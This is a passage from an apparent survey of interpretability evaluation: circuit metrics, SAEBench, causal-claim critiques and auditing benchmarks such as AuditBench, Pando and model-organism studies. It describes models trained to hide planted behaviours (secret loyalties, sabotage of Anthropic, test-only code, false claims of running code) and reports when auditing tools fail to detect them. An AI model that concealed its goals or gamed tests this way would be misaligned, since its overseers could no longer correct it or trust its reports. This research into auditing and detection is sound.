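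Another team combined several methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 on IOI with GPT-2. The two scores must come from different circuits, because circuits with an average faithfulness of 2.43 would have a CMD of at least 1.43. The results therefore don't show that this method can find a single circuit that does well on both measures.

In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported the best CMD on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. In October, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method, JuntaLearner, with the one in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026). The older method had the higher CPR on MIB, mostly because its circuits favored the right answer more strongly than the whole model did. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, on necessity and on a measure called net, which subtracts the average damage to other tasks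 from the damage to the target task. Each method did well on the scores closest to its training objective, since one learns by keeping a set of components and the other by changing it.

### Networks with a known circuit

When researchers know a network's real circuit, they can count how many of its connections a method finds. Researchers can build such networks in two ways. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the role of each component is known. InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues (2024), contains networks trained to follow a given program. The training rewards a network when swapping activations between inputs has the effect that the program implies.

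MIB includes one model of this kind, trained to perform IOI with a known circuit. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5. Ranking connections by their exact effects scored 0.28, worse than guessing, despite nearly perfect CMD on GPT-2. The gradient estimate scored 0.71, and so did IFR, which had done no better than random scores on some of the ordinary models. Methods can therefore rank quite differently on reproducing behaviour and on finding the right connections, although a single artificial model is limited evidence.

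Critics usually object that these networks, like the hand-built ones described earlier, are unlike naturally trained networks. Compiled weights implement one tidy program, while an ordinary network may use several overlapping strategies. Training a network to follow a program gives more natural weights but still forces it to use an algorithm it might not have learned otherwise. With normal training, though, researchers would not know which algorithm the network had learned. Mueller and colleagues also describe the tasks as relatively simple.

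Even when the circuit is known, testing it involves choosing which connections to keep. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that copying the listed connections from InterpBench could leave out contributions that InterpBench's own evaluator preserves, so they had to keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit. For discovered circuits, however, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that keeping all outgoing connections can make a circuit look better than it is, because its components then use connections that the discovery method never identified.

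### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Known circuits are also useful for testing the scores themselves. Geng and colleagues started from ten InterpBench circuits and four that people had identified in pretrained language models. They replaced some components of each circuit with others to make many circuits of equal size. For each pair of circuits, they compared faithfulness, which was how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the whole model's, with behaviour, which in most tasks was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the whole model on new prompts.

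When activations from other prompts replaced the missing signals, the circuit with worse behaviour had the higher faithfulness in 4.4–7.8% of pairs for the pretrained models and 0.7–16.3% for InterpBench. These figures cover circuits made for the experiment and exclude pairs that involve the original circuit. Among circuits that four automated methods had found in the pretrained models, the share was 13.2–24.4%.

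Replacing the missing signals with zeros often gave much worse results. On one InterpBench task, 71.7% of the comparisons with the known circuit favoured the circuit that behaved worse, which matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Geng and colleagues attribute such errors partly to the altered signals that the remaining components receive. Restoring selected signals from the intact model removed 96 of 100 persistent errors.

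The results for zeros need some caution because Geng and colleagues always measured behaviour with activations from other prompts in place of the missing signals, which favours a faithfulness score that uses the same replacement. But errors also occurred when the replacements matched, so the problem does not depend on this choice. The evidence supports reporting both a circuit's faithfulness and how often it gives the model's answer, and repeating the test with another replacement. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package, scores circuits in six ways because a single faithfulness metric can reverse the ranking of methods.

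### Finding where a model stores a variable

The second part of MIB tests how well a method finds the features that store a variable, such as the carry in addition. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the model might use, then uses the method to choose features that may store one of the algorithm's variables. Each test swaps the values of those features for their values on another input. The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

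MIB also includes tasks from RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues (2024) that tests whether a method can separate a model's representations of different attributes of the same entity. For example, a language model represents Paris as a city in France, in Europe, where people speak French. The evaluator takes the features that the method identified for country and copies their values from Tokyo to Paris. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still complete a sentence about the language of Paris with "French". Copying the entire activation would change both the country and the language, so it would pass the first check and fail the second.

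These are the average scores across layers for Llama-3.1, in per cent:

| Features | Position of the right answer | Carry in addition | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear projection | 81 | – | 70 |
| Linear directions learned from labels (DAS) | 77 | 54 | 58 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 47 | 53 |
| Selected SAE features | 58 | 38 | 50 |
| Entire activation | 46 | 35 | 47 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) unsurprisingly beats SAEs, because it uses supervision to learn directions that maximise the score, whereas SAEs learn their features without labels. Comparing SAE features with neurons is fairer, because the same supervised procedure selected both. The SAE features still scored worse than the model's own neurons at locating these variables on all three tasks.

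Mueller and colleagues note that a low score could mean that their models have no carry variable, or that the models store it in a form these methods can't find.

High scores can also mislead. The non-linear method in the top row came from the 2025 shared task. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods are flexible enough to find almost any variable, including ones that are not in the model, and call for further checks. A simpler method, much less able to find variables that are not in the model, also scored 70 on the country task, which is mildly reassuring but does not replace those checks.

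### Steering and SAEBench

AxBench measures how well methods steer a model towards a given concept. Steering usually means adding a direction to the model's activations as it runs so that it writes, for example, more about a topic or in a certain tone. Mueller and colleagues report that SAEs performed poorly on this benchmark too, compared with simple steering methods.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, scored more than 200 SAEs on eight metrics. Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuild a model's activations with few active features. SAEBench includes this measure but adds others, including these four:

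| Metric | Procedure | Sign of a good SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Find the feature that differs most between texts with and without a concept, and train a classifier on that feature alone | One feature is enough to recognise the concept |
| Automated interpretation | A language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which new texts will | The predictions are accurate |
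| Spurious correlation removal | Take a classifier that identifies professions partly by gender, and set a few gender features to zero | The classifier becomes better at identifying professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Train a classifier for each of several classes, and set the features linked to one class to zero | That class's classifier gets much worse and the others barely change |

The last two metrics test whether a small group of features holds all the information about a concept and little else. If information about gender is spread over 200 features, setting 20 of them to zero will leave much of it in place.

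None of these four metrics changes what the language model does. Sparse probing and the two removal metrics need only the SAE and stored activations, and automated interpretation is only a test of when a feature is active. A good score shows that an SAE separates information well, but the model might not use that information. Other SAEBench metrics do intervene on the model. One uses RAVEL, and another tests whether suppressing certain features removes the model's knowledge of biology without harming other knowledge.

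The metrics often gave different results from the traditional measure. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested sets of features, were slightly worse at rebuilding activations but clearly better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with SAE size. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks. A later section covers an audit of SAEBench and comparisons with randomised SAEs.

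### What good scores leave untested

Two papers argue that even good scores do not establish the causal claims that researchers base on them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, summarise their case as "Validation is not identification." An intervention shows what changed, but concluding that a particular mechanism was responsible requires further assumptions that the score does not test. The table combines their analysis with that of Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

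| Evidence | Untested assumption |
|---|---|
| Patching a component (giving it activations from another input) changes the output | The effect does not travel through a route that is normally inactive |
| A circuit reproduces the behaviour | No other circuit would do so equally well |
| Swapping a proposed variable gives the predicted outputs | The search found a variable that the model uses, not one that fits by accident |
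| Steering with an SAE feature changes the behaviour | The feature is a basic unit of the model, not one of many possible ways to divide up its activations |

A model with three units shows how a swap can succeed for the wrong reason. Let c be a concept with the value 1 or −1, and let the units be

u = c, v = 0, w = c

output = w + 2v

The output always equals c, and information about c reaches it only through w. The output does not depend on u, and v never changes. Suppose a researcher looks only at u and v and claims that the direction u + v stores the concept. To test this on an input with c = 1, the researcher sets u + v to the value it has when c = −1. The sum falls from 1 to −1, so each unit falls by 1. This sets v to −1, and the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, as the claim predicts. The swap also works in the other direction, so the claim gets a perfect score even though neither unit plays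 any part in the model's normal behaviour.

Other tests would expose the error. Setting u and v to zero leaves the output unchanged, so their necessity is 0. That result alone could mean that a backup took over, but the evaluator can also check v on ordinary inputs, where it is never −1. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that patching directions in language models can produce such illusions.

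Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the evidence they need: claims that two things occur together, claims that changing one changes the other on average, and claims about what would have happened on a particular input if something had been changed. They place most circuit results in the second group, although phrases such as "the circuit for refusal" suggest a stronger claim. For a single prompt, an evaluator can at least rerun the same network with a component removed, whereas a doctor cannot rerun a patient's illness without the drug. Deciding what to hold fixed during the rerun is harder, and that choice determined whether the name movers or their backups seemed more important.

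Both papers give only limited evidence of how common the problem is. Lin and Liu chose ten papers themselves and found that none had a section on such assumptions. They report the same result for a larger sample of 30 papers, but the coders of that sample saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could not have seen such a section. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could suggest more than the evidence supported, though they note that some of this wording may only be convention.

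Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. An evaluator would then know which experiment to run next, though this would not settle which mechanism is real. For a claim about u + v, for example, the evaluator would check the normal range of v to test the assumption about inactive routes.

### Is practical success enough?

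Neel Nanda and colleagues take a different approach, which they call pragmatic interpretability. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would mean progress towards their ultimate goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. For example, a method for detecting deception would have to catch deceptive answers in a realistic test. Scores for reconstructing activations or labelling features would not count as progress in themselves. This avoids the problem SAEBench exposed, that a better score on the traditional measure did not reliably bring better results elsewhere.

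Joshi and colleagues reply that a practical task is informative only if success on it carries over to the real goal. A method can succeed by using something that correlates with deception in the test but not elsewhere. They cite classifiers built on SAE features that failed when the data changed, and argue that the original data had not determined which features would generalise. They think researchers must know which explanations their evidence rules out to predict when a method will stop working.

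A pragmatist can answer that testing on new data revealed this failure, so the remedy is a harder and more varied test. That works well wherever such tests are possible, and people don't have to agree on what counts as the true mechanism. The answer is weaker where there is no ground truth, as with the earlier question of whether a model secretly suspects a test. A pragmatist then has to assume that the available tests resemble the real case, while Joshi and colleagues have to assume that the conditions behind their guarantees hold in it, which may be just as hard to check.

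## Planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether methods find it

Researchers can create a practical test with a known answer by training a model to behave oddly. They don't tell an investigator what the behaviour is, and they count how often the investigator identifies it. The planted behaviour plays the same role as the known rule in synthetic data, but it can be something people worry about, such as a secret loyalty. Researchers often call these models "model organisms".

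A tool's score is its uplift, which is how much it improves the investigator's success rate. If an investigator finds the behaviour in 40% of attempts by chatting with the model and in 50% with the tool, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

The first investigators were people. Marks and colleagues ran a game in 2025 in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. People cannot repeat a test once they know the answer, so newer benchmarks use AI agents, which can start each run with no memory of earlier ones.

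### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One version flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked, using a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

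The investigating agent could always chat with the model. In 12 of the 13 settings it also had a tool:

| Kind of tool | Examples |
|---|---|
| Black-box (uses only the model's text) | Let the model continue a plain text, or write the user's side of a conversation |
| Automated black-box | A second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the agent sees all the responses |
| White-box (uses the model's internals) | SAE features; the logit lens, which translates activations into words; activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations; steering |

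The agent made up to ten guesses in each run and succeeded if any was right. The experiment had 16 runs for each model and setting, or 11,648 in total.

In the revised results, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool. Automated black-box tools did best overall, while white-box tools helped only on some models. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker method of concealment, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger one. In the latter group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

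SAEs gave little benefit except with one group of models, which expressed scepticism about AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAE features, which pointed it towards AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs with activation oracles and with each of two of the automated black-box tools. SAEs also did worse than simpler methods on several SAEBench tasks.

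Allowing ten guesses makes the absolute success rates hard to interpret. Suppose an agent ignored the model and always submitted the same ten common faults. If four of them were among the 14 planted behaviours, it would succeed on 16 of the 56 models, or 29%. Comparisons between tools are safer because every setting allows the same number of guesses.

AuditBench also has no unmodified models among its targets, so it cannot measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did test for them. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the AI company Anthropic and did not flag either of two benign ones. This is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still have a 25% chance of clearing both. The saboteurs were also easier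 targets than AuditBench's models because they had not been trained in concealment.

### Useful evidence that agents fail to use

A tool can produce useful evidence without helping the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this by giving each tool's output to a judge that knew the planted behaviour and asking whether the output pointed to it. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes.

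Agents often don't use a tool they are given. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it. For behaviours that the automated version of this tool reliably brought out, agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs.

Tools can also distract or mislead the agents that use them. Agents that read summaries of conversations from Petri, a separate auditing program, tested the model themselves only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many of them spent their tests on suspicions taken from the summaries. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it did not have. On one group of models, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

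Finally, recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than guessing the behaviour from the evidence. One model wrote code that handled only the given test cases and presented it as a complete solution. Its SAE features included one for the format of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue for someone who already knows the behaviour. The agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

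A researcher who demonstrates a tool on a behaviour they planted is in the same position as the judge, so such demonstrations can make a tool look more useful than it is. However, a low score with an agent may be due to the agent rather than the tool. AuditBench used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles have not clearly helped interpretability agents in other work either.

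A newer tool shows a similar gap. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. Adding the adapter to a new model makes it more likely to describe its own behaviour. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models (89%), but an agent using it succeeded in only 59% of runs. The next-best tool scored 53%, but that comparison used AuditBench's earlier figures. The revised figure for the best black-box tool is 58.0%, so the adapter's lead is uncertain until someone tests both under the same conditions.

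### Would asking the model have been enough?

If better questions would have revealed the behaviour, the gain from a white-box tool may not come from information inside the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and presents a benchmark designed to control for it.

They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give false reasons, and a third had no training in explanation. An agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with a tool's output, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table shows its accuracy in per cent:

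| Information in addition to the ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | **81.8** | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching, a gradient-based attribution | **79.7** | 79.4 | **78.7** |
| Ordinary gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
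| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. In the other two groups, the gradient-based methods added about 3 to 5 points, and the other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit.

The successful tools were better at showing which facts mattered than at showing the full rule. In the group without explanation training, relevance patching raised the agent's score for naming the right facts from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100, a much larger gain than in predictive accuracy. The agent still had to work out the thresholds, such as how low a price had to be. For trees that used four facts, every method's accuracy was close to 60%, not far above guessing.

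Zhong and colleagues also examined what explained the variation in the tools' scores. For relevance patching, whether the hidden rule used a fact explained 56% of the variation. For the logit lens, it explained only 2%, while the identity of the fact explained 47%. The logit lens was therefore mostly detecting what the input was about rather than how the model used it.

A program that had no access to the model's internals, but knew that the rule was a decision tree, searched for trees that fit the ten decisions. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups. Its gain over the agent that had only the ten decisions was about half of relevance patching's gain in the first two groups and nearly all of it in the third. An auditor of an ordinary model, however, would not know what kind of rule to look for.

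### Traces left by the training

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant them by narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on a small range of material. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models trained this way. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and averaged the difference between the two models' activations on the first five tokens.

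These differences revealed what the training had been about. For a model trained to love cats, they translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty", and for one trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". An agent given this information did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model at identifying the general aim of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

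The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. When the researchers removed them, the models got worse at predicting their training material but better at predicting unrelated text. A tool that detects such traces may therefore fail on a behaviour that arose during broad training. Mixing unrelated text into the training material removed most of the traces but sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour.

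### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They used two models with about a billion parameters each and planted three harmless behaviours: belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They built 61 models using seven training methods. Six methods started from a finished model and trained it on example conversations, documents or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated data. The seventh put the behaviour into the pairs of answers used in the model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise naturally.

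The researchers made 96 more variants by distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of one that already has the behaviour. They excluded one variant because its text was incoherent.

A strong behaviour is easier to detect, so they adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Nearly all the directly trained models were within 6 percentage points of the version that learned the behaviour during the original training. Even so, the share of cases in which an activation oracle led to the right answer varied greatly:

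| How the model acquired the behaviour | Success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Average for the directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Direct training, as part of the original training on pairs of answers | 10.8% |
| Distilled from models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from models trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |
| Average for the distilled models | 16.3% |

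Planting the behaviour during the original training often made it the hardest to find, though the logit lens gave a different result for Italian food. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods depended on the behaviour, the tool and the underlying model. A change in how the researchers generated the training data also made the submarine behaviour harder to find. The order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers checked this only for the baking behaviour, which was hard to detect anyway.

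These results also cast doubt on mixing in unrelated data as a remedy. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the behaviour clearly harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

The tools generally did best when they could compare a model with a version from before the behaviour was planted. Outside auditors often have no such version, so a benchmark that supplies one tests an easier task than theirs, and its results may not hold when that version is unavailable.

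Distillation made behaviours hard to find, but the resulting low scores do not prove that the test is realistic, because natural faults may not resemble distilled ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual ways of planting behaviours leave traces because their training data is written in an unnatural style, which distilled models do not inherit.

### Damage to the rest of the model

Planting a behaviour can also damage the model's other abilities. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two models trained on false baking facts. Both showed the behaviour 71% of the time, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens produced words related to baking more often for the undamaged model. Across 19 models from the study by Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens also worked better on models with more general knowledge (a correlation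 of 0.76).

This pattern was less consistent in a new set of 163 medical models with planted biases about patients' race, gender or age. Wang and colleagues used a variant of the logit lens to look for words related to the bias. Among models with a racial bias, the method found more such words in those with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it found fewer in those that were better at conversation (−0.40). Preserving a model's abilities therefore does not make a test consistently easier or harder, but it does remove one difference between the model and those people actually use.

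One remedy is to average the trained model's weights with those of the original. In one model with an age bias, moving the weights a fifth of the way back to the original hardly changed how often the bias appeared. Moving them further recovered more of the model's medical accuracy but eventually weakened the bias too much.

### Steps for a fair test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether SAEs help to detect a model that secretly favours one lender's loans. The studies above suggest five steps:

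1. **Confirm that the behaviour exists.** Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B and found that only seven clearly showed their documented behaviour. To pass, a model had to show it on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower confidence limit for its lead over the original model had to exceed 20 points.
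2. **Match its strength.** If one model favours the lender in 90% of relevant answers and another in 40%, a difference in detection may have nothing to do with how they were trained. The evaluator should also check that the bias rarely appears in unrelated conversations and that the models' other abilities are intact.
3. **Vary the training.** The evaluator should plant the bias in several ways and in more than one underlying model, including by distillation, and report the results separately. An average could hide a tool that works only on models trained on documents.
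4. **Blind the investigator.** The investigator should not know which lender is involved or whether a particular model has any bias, so some of the models should be unmodified. A judge that knows the answer can score the final report. If that judge instead searches the tool's output for the lender's name, the result shows only that the evidence is there.
5. **Include a black-box comparison.** An investigator without the tool should get the same budget and good methods of questioning. Wang and colleagues gave their auditor 15 turns and charged two for each use of a white-box tool, so looking inside had to be worth more than two further questions.

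Researchers have to repeat the first step for each underlying model. Flattery and self-promotion failed the check on Qwen3-14B, but Sheshadri and colleagues describe both as easy to detect by chatting with the Llama versions. AuditBench's main scores come from the Llama models, so the Qwen result does not invalidate them.

### From planted to natural behaviours

A fair test can still mislead if tools work differently on behaviours that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether uplift carries over to such behaviours. An experiment with introspection adapters gives some reason for concern. Shenoy and colleagues found that when two behaviours were planted after the adapter was trained, it detected them in 22% and 26% of responses. When the behaviours were already in the underlying model before the adapter was trained, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Natural behaviours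 are also often present before an adapter is trained, although both behaviours in this experiment were planted.

Another option is to test methods on natural behaviours that researchers have found by other means. A large search by Chowdhury and colleagues found prompts that make the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it has not, but none that make it lash out at users. Kane and colleagues used these results to test their method, which trains a small share of a model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour to see whether the model picks it up unusually easily. Training 5% of those weights produced 64% of the effect of training them all when the behaviour was false claims about code, and none of the effect when it was angry outbursts.

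The method correctly separated the two behaviours, but it requires an auditor who already suspects the right behaviour. The ground truth is also less certain than with planted behaviours, because the model may have angry outbursts that a search fails to find.

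## Measuring whether explanations help people predict a model

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Researchers test this with three common tasks:

- **Forward simulation:** participants see a new input and predict the model's output.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** participants see an input and the model's output, then predict the output after a change to the input.
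- **Error detection:** participants see a prediction and decide whether to accept or correct it.

The usual score for the first two is a gain, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) writes as

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose people predict a loan model's decisions on 100 applicants. They get 60 right without explanations and 68 right with them, so the gain is 8 percentage points.

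Participants who know the subject can score well without understanding the model. If a model is correct about 90 of 100 applicants, a participant who ignores it and always gives the right answer will score 90%. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, which would lower that participant's score to 50%. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird photographs, instead counts separately how often people pick the model's answer and how often they pick the true one.

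An explanation can also reveal the answer. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability, so people can predict the output for an input that LIME has just explained without understanding the model. Three earlier studies used the same examples for explaining and testing, but Hase and Bansal used separate ones in forward simulation. They also made participants answer every question, because otherwise an explanation that covered only a few easy cases could get a high score.

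### Trees, regressions and very small networks

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 people online a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. The models had two to five unnamed inputs, so participants could not rely on outside knowledge. Participants first calculated each model's output, using a form that led them through the arithmetic for the regression and the network. They then predicted the output after a small change to one input. They could still see their earlier work but had no form for a new calculation. The table covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried.

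| Model | Original output right | Output after the change right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing gives 50% in the first two columns, and the network's 54% is not reliably above that. The second task is the better test of understanding, because some people could follow the network's arithmetic to the right answer without learning what a small change would do.

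The regression result is also poor for a model that people often treat as a standard of readability. If everyone who could not work out the answer guessed, a score of 64% would mean that only 28% of participants worked it out. But the task was mostly arithmetic, whereas reading the direction of an effect from a coefficient requires none.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations, such as comparisons and multiplications, that a computer needs to run each model. In one tree, a path with five questions took 17 operations and a path with ten took 32. People took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy clearly fell with the count for trees, but not for regressions or networks, which covered a narrower range of counts. The networks always needed more operations than the regressions, so the study doesn't show whether people found them harder because of the extra operations or because of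 the type of model.

### Visible coefficients and missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested linear models in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight inputs, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. All four versions gave the same prices for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed. Participants guessed the model's price, saw it, and then gave their own estimate.

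The models added $350,000 to an apartment's price for each bathroom. The researchers tested whether people would notice a mistake by inventing a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the models priced far too high. In the last column of the table, a higher estimate means people corrected the model less.

| Version of the model | Average error in guessing the model's price | Average estimate for the odd apartment |
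|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible coefficients | $132,000 | $1.48 million |
| Two inputs, hidden coefficients | $206,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight inputs, visible coefficients | $261,000 | $1.38 million |
| Eight inputs, hidden coefficients | $239,000 | $1.25 million |

People predicted the two-input model best when they saw its coefficients. When the model had eight inputs, people who saw the coefficients predicted it worst, which supports Lipton's point that a linear model can be too large to follow.

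People corrected the model's mistake least when they used the version they could simulate best. Those who saw the model's coefficients generally stayed closer to its inflated price than those who did not. The apartment in that test was invented and had no true price, but people who saw coefficients were also less accurate about a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Seeing coefficients did not help with ordinary apartments either, where people would have done better to adopt the model's price unchanged. They followed the two-input model with visible coefficients no more closely than the eight-input model with hidden ones.

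A second experiment with lower prices gave similar results. The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message that pointed out the unusual apartments, and for them, seeing the coefficients was essentially no longer a disadvantage. People who are shown a model's parameters may therefore also need a warning about unusual inputs.

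### Explanations of neural networks

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on networks that classified movie reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as above or below $50,000. Anchor finds a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction, the prototype method shows the most similar stored example, and the decision boundary method shows small edits that would reverse the prediction. The fourth method was LIME, and the fifth was a composite of the other four. The 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Without explanations, they correctly predicted the networks' outputs 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes.

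| Method | Gain on reviews (points) | Gain on incomes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 9 to 13 points, and only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant. That result is uncertain, because if ten independent comparisons had no real effects, at least one would still look this strong about 13% of the time. Participants also saw the training examples a second time when the explanations appeared, and this repetition alone may have helped them.

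An explanation can be right about the original input but useless for a changed one. In one test item, Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" made a review positive. The test replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and participants had to guess.

Newer studies often test explanations that a language model writes about its own answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no follow-up questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 right answers out of 700, which could be chance. The difference also depended on how the researchers wrote the follow-up questions, ranging from −2 points for one kind to +6 for another. When a follow-up nearly repeated the original question, people mostly predicted the same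 answer and were right even without an explanation, so an explanation could add little.

### Convincing explanations and unsuitable participants

In the same study, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than the small change in accuracy justified. Some explanations led people to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. The comparison sounded relevant but did not determine the model's answer, and a participant concluded from it that the model would call police work dangerous.

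Asking people to rate an explanation will not reveal whether it helps them predict a model. Hase and Bansal's participants rated the composite method among the best, although it produced no clear gain in prediction. Across all methods, the researchers found no evidence that people predicted better when they rated an explanation more highly, though the data cannot rule out a modest link. People's confidence can be informative. For one method in *Keeping Parts Honest*, it averaged 2.95 out of 4 when they were right and 2.32 when they were wrong. Evaluators can use ratings to measure preference, but they need to test people's predictions to measure understanding.

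The results also depend on who participates. An expert may use a detail that means nothing to a lay person, or may already predict the model so well that an explanation adds nothing. A method that gives technical explanations may look useless only because the participants could not understand them. A study should therefore recruit people whose knowledge is similar to that of the intended users, and report how accurately they predict the model without explanations, which shows how much room there was to improve.

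### Scoring descriptions of neurons

Researchers often test a description of a neuron by showing raters the images that activate it most strongly and asking whether the description fits. This test rewards descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a set of images contains 20 dogs and 180 other animals, and a neuron is active on all the dogs and nothing else. The description "animal" fits every image that activates the neuron, yet 90% of the animals don't activate it. The test also fails to catch descriptions that are too narrow. If the strongest images all show poodles, "poodle" fits them but leaves out the other dogs that activate the neuron.

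*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across all images. In the example, if the neuron is either on or off, "dog" scores 1 and "animal" scores 0.29.

This measure is expensive because someone has to check every image for the concept. With three raters per image, one description would cost about $600. A random sample is cheaper but may contain no dogs at all. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore made two changes:

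1. **Choosing images.** They mostly showed raters images that activated the neuron strongly and that SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, judged likely to contain the concept. They then gave these images less weight to correct for choosing them more often. This cut the cost about 30-fold.
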